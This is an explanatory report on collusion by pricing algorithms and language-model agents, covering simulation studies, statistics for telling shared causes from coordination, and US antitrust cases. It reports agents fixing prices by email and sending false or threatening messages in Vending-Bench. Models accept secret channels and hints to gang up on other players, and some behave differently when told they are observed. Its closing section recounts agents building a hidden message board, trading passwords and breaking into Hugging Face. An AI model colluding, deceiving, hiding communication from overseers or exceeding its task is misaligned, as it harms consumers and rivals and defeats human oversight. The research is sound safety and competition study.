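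High prices alone do not prove that programs punish price cuts. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes a simpler cause. If sellers repeatedly estimate how demand responds to price but use the wrong model of demand, the price that looks best to them can be above the competitive level, even when no seller threatens to punish price cuts.

The best-known evidence from outside simulations is the study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and co-authors, mentioned earlier. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* cites it as part of the growing evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices in real markets.

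Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer brought language models into this research in 2024. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they asked whether such agents reach prices above the competitive level, whether they do so without being told to collude, and by what mechanism. Unlike Q-learning programs, language models can take on a new market from a description in ordinary language. Ghaemi also describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and co-authors in which language-model sellers, each with several products, came to specialise in different ones without communicating. Specialisation is a weaker sign of collusion than a high price, since sellers in a competitive market may specialise too.

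The prompts in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) show what a recent version of the pricing game looks like from the agent's side. In each round the agent receives up to 100 rounds of history, with its own prices, sales and profits and its opponent's prices. It replies with a price, a reason and a strategy for later rounds. In the one-round version, the prompt also gives the formula for seller *i*'s sales:

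*q_i* = exp((*a* − *p_i*)/*μ*) / [Σ exp((*a* − *p_j*)/*μ*) + exp(*a*₀/*μ*)].

The quality of the products is *a*, the appeal of buying nothing is *a*₀, and a low *μ* means buyers switch readily to the cheaper seller. Seller *i*'s profit is (*p_i* − *c*)*q_i*, where *c* is its cost. The prompt sets *μ* at 0.1. If *a* = 2, *a*₀ = 0 and *c* = 1, two competing sellers would charge about 1.20 and earn 0.10 each. If they colluded perfectly, they would charge about 1.87 and earn 0.38 each. A seller that cheated would do best by charging about 1.67, and would earn 0.57 until its rival responded. With these profits, the inequality gives a threshold of about 0.4 when the rival notices after one round and 0.73 when it takes three.

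Newer studies find that high prices appear in some groups of models more than in others. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers and compared the models' written reasoning with what drove their prices. The most collusive model's reasoning was accurate about its intent to cooperate but not about how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning was most accurate about how it set its prices still priced above the competitive level in both markets. Mixed groups may be less of a problem. Keppo and co-authors (2026), as summarised in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), found that such collusion weakens when the sellers differ as much as they typically do in real deployments.

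### Price-fixing by email in Vending-Bench

Li and colleagues describe Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the company Andon Labs in which several agents, typically four, each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and has to stop after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. The agents can see their competitors' prices and stock, buy from suppliers, and send one another goods, money and private emails. Only the recipient and the researchers can read an email sent to an agent. The instructions tell the agents to run a profitable business and neither encourage nor forbid collusion.

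In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to Gemini 3 Pro under the name Charlie Downs. It said that it and two other operators had been discussing prices, suggested 2.50 dollars for standard items and 3 dollars for water, and offered to share supplier contacts as an inducement to join. Futurism reports that the price of water rose to 3 dollars in a run where Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel.

Later models have continued to collude on prices, at varying rates. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only model to initiate price collusion. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone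 to forming cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but after Andon Labs adjusted for this, its rate of coordination emails was still more than double.

The agreements often failed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act but later proposed price floors and a split of the products. Email made it easy to reach an agreement, but prices were public and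 cheating was still profitable often enough for agents to try it.

The best measure of how common such messages are comes from Li and colleagues, who examined 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models. A language model sorted the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. They labelled 12.6 per cent, about 325 emails, as misaligned, a category that covers false claims, manipulation, threats and collusion. Most were false claims rather than collusion. An agent that had received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, and the odds were 1.58 times as high when stock was low. The team does not claim that either factor caused the misbehaviour.

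The figures include emails that propose fixed prices, even if nothing comes of them, and emails that signal coordination without an explicit agreement. They exclude price changes that an agent makes on its own, so they miss collusion that agents reach only by watching and responding to one another's prices. Every agent in the Arena has email, so the runs cannot show how much of the coordination depended on it.

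### The secret-tools experiment

Zeng and Rudzicz had the same agents play games with and without a private channel, and also tested whether agents would agree to use one. They offered a second secret tool, a strategic hint given only to the two partners. The hint makes the experiment especially useful because it gives the partners a shared plan without letting them talk.

Both games had four players. In Liar's Bar, each player holds five cards and lays down one to three face down, claiming that they match the round's target card. Only the next player may challenge. Whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of a simulated revolver with one bullet in six chambers, so the risk of elimination rises from one in six on the first pull to certainty on the sixth. Players score for catching bluffs, letting honest plays pass and surviving. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing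 if nobody cleans a nearby river. Players can also "zap" a neighbour, which freezes them for five steps.

A tool became active only if both partners consented. The first agent picked its partner from a shuffled list, neither agent faced a penalty for refusing, and the other players never learned of the alliance.

Four small open models played the games: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Zeng and Rudzicz ran each condition three times. A run of Liar's Bar lasted 50 games, with the offer at game 20. A run of Cleanup lasted 20 games, with the channel offered at game 5 and the hint at game 10. The table gives average scores per game before and after those points.

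| Game and condition | Insiders, before → after | Outsiders, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, no tool | 8.4 → 8.7 | 3.9 → 3.9 |
| Liar's Bar, private channel | 10.3 → 31.8 | 3.0 → 3.1 |
| Liar's Bar, shared hint | 11.9 → 21.9 | 2.4 → 3.1 |
| Cleanup, private channel | 6.8 → 5.9 | 5.5 → 0.3 |
| Cleanup, shared hint | 6.4 → 6.6 | 6.2 → 0.1 |

In the Cleanup runs without a tool, the same pairs of players showed no significant change in their scores.

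In Liar's Bar, insiders challenged each other less once the private channel opened. Their challenge rate fell from 98 to 31 per cent of plays, while their bluffing rate rose only from 44 to 51 per cent. Of the 1,869 private messages the agents exchanged, about 80 per cent gave the contents of a hand, and about 74 per cent contained a promise not to challenge. A player whose partner comes next can bluff safely if the partner keeps that promise.

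In this game, the outsiders averaged 3.1 points once the channel was open, which is below the 3.9 that the same players scored in the runs without a tool but close to their average of 3.0 before the channel opened. Some of the insiders' gain may come from challenging less, which a player could do without a partner. A player earns two points for letting an honest play pass, and the insiders had hardly ever done so before. A control group of single players told to challenge less often would help separate the effect of challenging less from the effect of working with a partner.

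The harm in Cleanup is much clearer. Zapping made up about 65 per cent of the insiders' actions both before and after the channel opened, but the outsiders almost stopped cleaning and zapping, and their scores collapsed. Zeng and Rudzicz suggest that insiders avoid zapping each other and target the same victim. This kind of coordination can ruin the other players' scores without increasing the number of attacks.

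Insiders in Cleanup did about as much damage with the hint as with the channel, so conversation added little beyond a shared plan. In Liar's Bar, insiders gained about 10 points with the hint and 21 with the channel, perhaps because a partner's hidden cards change every round and no general plan can reveal them. The comparison is rough because the researchers wrote the hints while the agents wrote their own messages, and because different pairs of insiders used the hint and the channel in Cleanup.

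### What made agents refuse

In the willingness tests, ten of twelve models accepted nearly every offer that called the tool unfair, but acceptance did not always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the channel, but only 30 per cent of those offers led to an active alliance, because it often invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused every invitation. For the hint, the figure was 3 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 had the same problem, with 23 per cent for the channel and 5 per cent for the hint. One model that refuses can therefore block many alliances, at least when others often invite it.

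Ethical warnings reduced acceptance the most among large models. When the offer raised ethical concerns about using the tool, the eight larger models accepted it between 0 and 16 per cent of the time. Three of the four small models still accepted at least 55 per cent of the time, and adding a threat of penalties lowered their acceptance rates to between 33 and 65 per cent. Zeng and Rudzicz point out that someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to include such a warning.

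Changing the goal had a less consistent effect. After Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint only 14 per cent of the time but accepted the channel every time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate fell to 24 per cent for the hint and 68 per cent for the channel. Results for the eight open models did not change. Repeated moral arguments over ten offers lowered GPT-4.1's acceptance rate from 100 to 40 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 kept accepting.

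Three of the four newer models refused the openly unfair offer more often. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair channel 6 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 accepted it 10 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it. The exception was Claude Opus 5, which accepted it every time. When the researchers described the channel neutrally, all four models always accepted it.

### Auctions with the messages switched off

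*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison, though with models that are now well out of date. Five buyers and five sellers, all running GPT-4.1, traded metal over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 dollars to a seller and 100 to a buyer, which put the competitive price at 90. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and in another ten they could not. The prompt did not suggest using the messages to collude.

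With messages, the sellers' asking prices stayed above $90 on average and grew more alike over time. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, although the confidence intervals overlap.

The sellers did not profit from this. Their combined profit averaged 451 dollars with messages and 613 without, again with overlapping intervals. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests about 43 completed trades a session with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers seem to have agreed on prices that buyers would not pay. Their high asking prices did produce more profit towards the end, so a longer auction might have favoured them.

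The channel helped the sellers agree but did not help them choose a good plan, which suggests that a channel does not always make collusion succeed. *Colosseum* uses the term "collusion on paper" for a related failure, in which a coalition attempts to collude but the attempt does not show up in its measured behaviour.

### A watched channel and an unwatched one

To show what privacy adds, an experiment must compare the same channel with and without an observer, rather than a channel with no channel. Agrawal and colleagues came close in another part of their experiment. They told sellers that an overseer was reading their messages and that colluders would lose their trading licence. If the overseer found serious collusion, all sellers could send only very short messages from then on. The average trade price fell from $90.52 to $86.24, and this time the confidence intervals did not overlap.

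The effect disappeared when the sellers were under pressure. In another condition, the chief executive sent a message saying that management was scoring the average price of their trades and would decommission agents with poor margins. Prices rose to $96.26 without oversight and $96.16 with it. Combined profit was no higher than in the ordinary sessions, which suggests that the agents put the average price ahead of total profit.

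Zeng and Rudzicz found that newer models also responded to observation, but not always sensibly. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair hint 68 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent when told that an outside evaluator could inspect its decision. When told that the evaluator could not inspect it, the model again accepted 68 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including one that could not see its decision. It may have been responding to the word "evaluator" more than to any risk of exposure.

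### From games to deployed agents

Games are useful for isolating causes because a researcher can switch off the messages, keep the model, market and instructions the same, and see what changes. Games can also show that a behaviour needs no special training, since none of the models in the secret-tools experiment received any.

These experiments cannot show how often deployed agents collude. In the secret-tools experiment, the acceptance rate ranged between 0 and 100 per cent depending on how the offer was worded, so no single figure applies to a company that writes its own instructions. The games also fix the number of sellers and leave out much of what breaks up real cartels, such as new competitors, suspicious customers and staff who report their employer.

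The available experiments may also understate the risk. The secret-tools games used very small models, and the researchers did not observe how GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 played after accepting a private channel. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that agents currently struggle to treat one another as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Lasting collusion between rival firms' agents would depend on this skill, and developers have good commercial reasons to improve it.

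Real markets could provide better evidence, but the data are hard to assemble. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by one organisation, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that governs every agent can repeat the laboratory comparison on its own system. In a shared marketplace, the sellers' agents belong to different firms, but the marketplace's owner may control the messaging service. The owner could then allow messages between sellers' agents in some product categories, block them in others, and compare the prices customers pay.

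## Shared infrastructure, shared models and behaviour that only looks coordinated

Two pricing agents that keep charging the same price may be talking to each other, or they may only share a cloud, a model or a data vendor. Their prices can look much the same in each case. A shared model, dataset, vendor or market signal that makes agents act alike without any contact between them is called a common cause. An operator who mistakes a common cause for collusion may block legitimate messages without changing the prices.

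### Four ways to look alike

A shared cloud host mostly affects when agents act and whether they can act. If two bicycle shops' agents both stop changing prices at 14:10 and resume at 14:55, their host probably had an outage. The host's records would show it, and a florist's agent on the same servers would have stopped too. A shared protocol such as A2A explains even less, since it fixes only the format of messages and the agents decide the content.

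Agents that use the same model tend to give similar answers to similar questions. If two agents set the same price, a tester can check whether this tendency explains it by giving the same instructions and data to a copy of the model that has had no contact with either agent. If the copy picks the same price, the model and its inputs are enough to explain the match.

Agents that use the same data vendor change their behaviour together when the vendor's figures change. The vendor's mistakes are especially useful evidence of this. If the vendor lists a local festival in the wrong week and two shops that use its data both raise their prices that week, they are probably following the vendor rather than actual demand.

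When agents coordinate through messages, what one does depends on what the other sent. The clearest sign is an action that relies on private information. Suppose a flood ruins one shop's stock, only the shop and its agent know, and a rival's agent raises its prices within the hour. The rival's agent must have learned of the flood somehow, though a supplier could have told both agents.

| What the agents share | What usually matches | Change that should end the match |
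|---|---|---|
| Cloud or protocol | Timing of activity and outages | Move one agent to another host |
| Model | Choices and mistakes on the same inputs | Give one agent a different model |
| Vendor or data | Reactions to the vendor's figures, including wrong ones | Give one agent data from elsewhere |
| Messages | Choices that depend on what the other agent sent | Block or alter the messages |

Two agents that share a model and a vendor can also collude, so finding a common cause for their similar behaviour does not rule out collusion.

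### Matching 82 per cent of the time without contact

Suppose demand is high half the time. Each of two agents sets a high price with probability 0.9 when demand is high and 0.1 when it is low, and each ignores the other. When demand is high, both choose the high price with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both choose the low price with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so their prices match 82 per cent of the time. When demand is low, these two probabilities swap, so the overall figure is also 82 per cent.

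An investigator who doesn't know about demand sees two agents that each charge the high price half the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would match 50 per cent of the time, so the observed match rate of 82 per cent looks like strong evidence of a deal.

The link disappears once she sorts the record by demand. Each agent charges the high price in 90 per cent of the high-demand weeks, and both charge it in 81 per cent of them, as expected if they chose independently (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

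Now suppose both agents charge the high price in 87 per cent of high-demand weeks in the sorted record, instead of 81. This still does not prove contact, because sorting by demand does not remove the effect of forecasting errors the agents share. Both might buy forecasts from a vendor that wrongly predicts low demand in one high-demand week out of ten. If each agent sets the high price with probability 0.98 after a correct forecast and 0.18 after a wrong one, its overall rate is still 0.9, but both set the high price with probability 0.9 × 0.98² + 0.1 × 0.18², or about 0.87.

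She could find out about the vendor and sort the record again, but another hidden cause might remain. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove a general version of this for models that answer test questions. For any pattern of right and wrong answers across a group of models, some hidden factor makes the models independent once it is known. To see why, suppose two agents each choose between two prices, and let the hidden factor have four settings, one for each combination of prices. Once the setting is known, both prices are certain, so no correlation remains.

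A made-up factor of this kind is not an acceptable excuse, but the result means that an investigator has to decide which common causes are plausible before she can call a leftover link suspicious. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing these causes from theory, trying several reasonable sets, and looking for an explanation when the sets give different answers.

The opposite mistake, missing real collusion, is also possible. Suppose the two agents would normally charge the high price in five out of ten high-demand weeks, but agreed in January to do so in nine. If each then followed the plan independently, no link between their prices would remain after sorting the weeks by demand, because the deal changed how often they charge the high price without making their weekly choices depend on each other.

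### Changing one thing at a time

Cutting the channel gives stronger evidence than any way of sorting past records, because the investigator decides when the messages stop. If she picks the weeks at random, hidden causes such as demand and faulty forecasts will be about equally common in weeks with and without messages. A reliable difference in the match rate must then come from the cut. Agrawal and colleagues used this logic by running their simulated auctions with and without messages between sellers.

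In the worked example, the agents would still match 82 per cent of the time after the cut. If messages had raised the rate to 90 per cent, it would fall. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that eight-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level would require about 290 pricing rounds with messages and 290 without. Real prices in neighbouring rounds tend to be related, so the test would probably need more rounds.

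A drop shows that the messages mattered, but they may have carried honest news about demand. To find out, she would have to read them or test which ones affect the rate. If the rate doesn't drop, the agents may have a second channel, or may still be following a plan they agreed on earlier. She could rule out the earlier plan by wiping the agents' memories when she cuts the channel.

Replacing one agent's model tests whether the agents acted alike because they ran the same model. A fall in the match rate would fit that explanation, but the agents may also have been colluding in a way that works best between similar models, since Keppo and co-authors found that collusion weakens when sellers differ. If the match rate holds after the channel is cut and falls only when the model changes, the shared model is the better explanation.

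The replacement has to be different enough, and another company's model may not be.

### How alike different models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, because good models will agree on right answers anyway. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent.

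Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Replacing one leading model with another may therefore make less difference than an investigator expects.

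However, comparing models with the random baseline overstates the evidence that they are alike. Many exam questions include one wrong answer designed to tempt people, and two unrelated models could both choose it.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline on a newer group of 38 models, which gave 703 pairs. Each model answered every question in ten benchmarks five times. For each pair, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would coincide anyway. They then calculated

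*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

which is 0 if a pair agrees only as often as expected and 1 if it agrees whenever either model is wrong. The average was about 0.14, much less dramatic than 60 per cent against 33. Even this may be too high. The baseline allows for tempting wrong answers, but when it estimates how often both models will be wrong, it uses each model's overall error rate, as though every question were equally hard.

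Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a standard method from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on both the model's ability and the question's difficulty. The excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs became slightly negative. Difficulty has the same role in these real data as demand has in the worked example.

They also found that the method can miss a similarity shared by every model in the sample. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models did not seem especially alike, because the method treated any question all of them missed as a hard one. The similarity appeared after they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. The same could happen in a market. If every bicycle shop in a town belongs to a cartel, an investigator who studies only that town may attribute the shops'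 high prices to high demand.

Some similarity seems to be real. Models on the Hugging Face leaderboard still fell into two clusters that neither accuracy nor subject specialisation explained well, and the clusters lined up with the models' developers and families.

A high correlation between models' forecasting errors is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single oracle with some noise. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even unrelated forecasts can have highly correlated errors. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and pick unrelated numbers around 50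 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the questions resolve as yes, the variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each forecast is 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86.

There is less research on open-ended choices, which are closer to what agents do. Tieman and Markou also collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, pairs of models averaged between 0.61 and 0.84. But this similarity did not predict which pairs would make the same mistakes. A measure based on file compression was a better predictor. It measures how much smaller two replies become when a program compresses them together, after allowing for which characters they contain. The least similar pairs on this measure had an average *κ* of 0.09, compared with 0.17 for the most similar pairs.

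That could help an investigator choose a replacement model, although Tieman and Markou did not test it for this purpose. They tested models without tools or memory and point out that an agent's instructions, tools and history could increase or reduce the differences. None of these studies measured how often agents on different models set the same price.

### Rivals that buy the same software

Courts face a similar problem in competition cases when rivals use the same pricing software and prices rise. They have to decide whether the software was a common cause of the increases or a way for the rivals to agree on them.

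American lawyers compare the second possibility to a wheel, with the vendor as the hub, its contracts with the rivals as the spokes, and an agreement among the rivals as the rim. A plaintiff usually has to show that the separate contracts harmed competition, unless the rivals also agreed with each other, in which case the arrangement can amount to price-fixing and the plaintiff does not have to prove its effects.

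Competitors rarely put the agreement among themselves, the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in writing. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) describes how American enforcement agencies have tried to prove such an agreement. The agencies argue that a vendor can in effect invite competitors to act together, and that each competitor can accept by signing up, even if the competitors never deal with each other directly. They also argue that sellers can break the law by using a common algorithm to set their starting prices, even if their final prices differ.

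*Gibson v. Cendyn* tested whether a claim can succeed without a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves. Visitors to Las Vegas sued several casino hotels that had licensed GuestRev, a program that recommends room prices. They first claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another to use the program and follow its advice. On appeal they dropped that claim and argued only that the separate licences, taken together, had raised prices.

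The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this on 15 August 2025. Its opinion (*Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, FindLaw) compares the software to a market research firm. If several hotels hire the same firm and learn that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late checkout, but each still has a reason to compete for guests. The hotels had also adopted the software at different times, from Caesars in late 2004 to two others by 2014, which makes a joint decision harder to infer.

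According to the plaintiffs, Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90 per cent of its recommendations. If two hotels received the same high-or-low recommendation and each independently followed it 90 per cent of the time, they would match 82 per cent of the time, like the agents in the worked example. The court did not treat high acceptance as a restraint, since a hotel might follow the recommendations simply because it trusted them.

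The ruling is narrow. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the court noted that its analysis might change if a vendor shared such data. It also said that hotels could still be liable if they agreed among themselves to follow non-binding advice. The court left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices. That question could matter for AI agents, since many firms will want an agent that sets prices without human approval.

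The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, urged the full court to rehear the case and objected to the causal link the judges had required between the licences and a restraint of trade. The court refused on 11 December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026 (Arcieri, 2026, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*). The decision therefore stands in the Ninth Circuit, but the Supreme Court's refusal does not make it binding elsewhere in the country.

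**RealPage** sells software that recommends rents. The federal government and several states sued it in 2024, and the case depends on the kind of data-sharing that was missing from *Gibson*. According to the Oregon Attorney General's *Rent-pricing case moves forward* (2026), the states allege that landlords had to hand over private data such as their actual rents, their discounts and which flats would soon be empty. They also allege that RealPage pooled this data to recommend rents to all the landlords, and pushed property managers to accept the recommendations automatically.

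According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), filed that November, the federal government's settlement with RealPage bars the company's software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. ProPublica, the news organisation whose 2022 investigation drew attention to the software, reports that RealPage must also stop gathering such information through market surveys, remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. A judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026).

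The settlement did not end the litigation. *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (Perlman, 2026) reported on 1 October that the court had refused to dismiss the states' case. In a separate suit by renters in Tennessee, a judge gave final approval on 15 October to settlements worth 359.9 million dollars with 41 property companies, which deny wrongdoing (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Those settlements don't cover RealPage itself, and the suit against it continues, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. As of early November 2026, the landlords have paid, but the settlements did not decide whether the pooling was illegal.

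California amended its main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, through Assembly Bill 325, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as a method used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to recommend or influence a price. It forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and separately forbids coercing another business into adopting the recommended price.

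The definition covers public as well as confidential data. GuestRev would probably meet it, because a companion tool fed it competitors' public prices. But hotels that bought the program independently and without coercion would still have a good defence, so the law does not ban shared pricing software as such.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under the Cartwright Act. A complaint must make a conspiracy plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. At that stage, customers typically have little evidence beyond the pattern of prices. The defendants hold the contracts, data feeds and messages that could show whether that pattern came from a common cause or an agreement.

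### When infrastructure carries messages

The two American cases also differ in whether the shared software passed information between competitors. The court understood that what one hotel entered into Cendyn's software did not affect its advice to another. The states say RealPage's software used one landlord's vacancies to recommend rents to a rival, which would pass information between landlords without their reading each other's files.

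Any shared system can become a channel if one agent can write to it and another can read what it wrote. Suppose the agents of two competing repair shops use the same online parts catalogue, which has a notes field for reporting wrong part numbers. At first the notes contain only corrections. Then one agent writes that its shop is fully booked north of the river until Friday. The other agent, which reads the notes whenever it orders parts, raises its shop's prices there.

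The first agent may have misunderstood what the field was for, and the second may have treated the note as ordinary market information. A single exchange like this is weak evidence of coordination. The evidence is stronger if the exchanges continue, if the notes have nothing to do with parts, and if each agent's prices follow the other's notes. The catalogue's owner could test whether prices follow the notes by hiding them from one agent in randomly chosen weeks.

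In 2026, OpenAI's agents turned a package server, which normally supplies software components, into a message board. Like notes left in a shared folder, this is a closed channel if nobody responsible for the agents knows about it. It is easy to overlook because an operator listing its agents' means of communication will probably think of email and messaging, not a package server. Reid and colleagues include agent populations capturing shared infrastructure among the failures that governance has to prevent.

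Agents can also write and read public prices, which competition depends on, so this ability alone is not enough to make a system suspect. It matters more whether the agents use it to share information that competitors would normally keep private, or to make and accept proposals.

### Whether sharing is itself a danger

Some researchers regard shared infrastructure as a risk even without collusion. Spiro compares it to planting one crop variety in every field, which works well until a disease arrives, and to banks that use the same risk models and get into trouble at the same time.

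Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms ranked the applicants with randomly chosen language models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked them at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. Random ranking is an extreme comparison, because competent human recruiters would also agree that some people do not suit the job, but a rejected applicant still gets far fewer than 20 independent opinions from the 20 firms.

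The danger extends to oversight, because an operator may use one model to check another's work and assume that the second will catch what the first missed. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

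An obvious objection is that this reasoning would make nearly all computing suspect, since most businesses share cloud providers, operating systems and payment networks with their rivals. The judges in *Gibson* worried about a rule that would force a hotel to avoid a good supplier that a competitor already used, and perhaps settle for a worse one. When the most accurate models are also the ones that agree most, a firm that wants an independent second opinion may have to accept a less accurate one.

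The reply is a convincing objection to treating shared infrastructure as evidence of collusion. If nine in ten honest pairs of sellers use the same cloud provider, and so do nine in ten colluding pairs, finding that two sellers share a provider doesn't change the odds that they are colluding. A tool that feeds one seller's private data into the other's prices can be stronger evidence. If one honest pair in fifty has such a tool and one colluding pair in five does, finding it multiplies the odds of collusion by ten.

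Showing that agents behaved alike because they share a model or infrastructure, and not because they colluded, does less to address the worry that they will fail together. A hospital that runs two backup generators from one fuel tank has done nothing wrong, but it has less protection than it paid for. An operator that relies on one model to check another is in a similar position. It can test for this by giving both models the same questions with known answers and counting the mistakes they share.

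## Two cases from 2026: agents that built their own message boards

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing found ways to leave one another messages, although OpenAI meant each to work alone. They used an internal server that supplied software packages, and in July the messages led to a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Other agents, which outside researchers attribute to OpenAI, left messages on a nearly abandoned German wiki.

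Two detailed accounts of the Hugging Face case appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and transcripts. OpenAI admitted three outside researchers to its offices for this investigation: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. When either account describes what an agent wanted or believed, the evidence is usually the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts.

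### From one note to a message board

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login so that they could install software, and the same login let them read and write notes.

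The board grew through June, and by the end of the month agents were using it to trade commands and passwords. On 4 July they sent the server so much traffic that it went down. OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, which erased the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests the next day.

One of those tests was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got into the target, using only the flaw named in the task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95 per cent of those that later attacked Hugging Face ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, with some of its safeguards switched off.

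One agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, concluded after hours of work that its task was impossible. It had already noticed that it could leave entries on the new server where other agents would see them. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. (OpenAI dates the first entry on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July. That was probably one of PHASEONE10841's tests, since it found out that it could write to the server about seven hours before it asked for help.)

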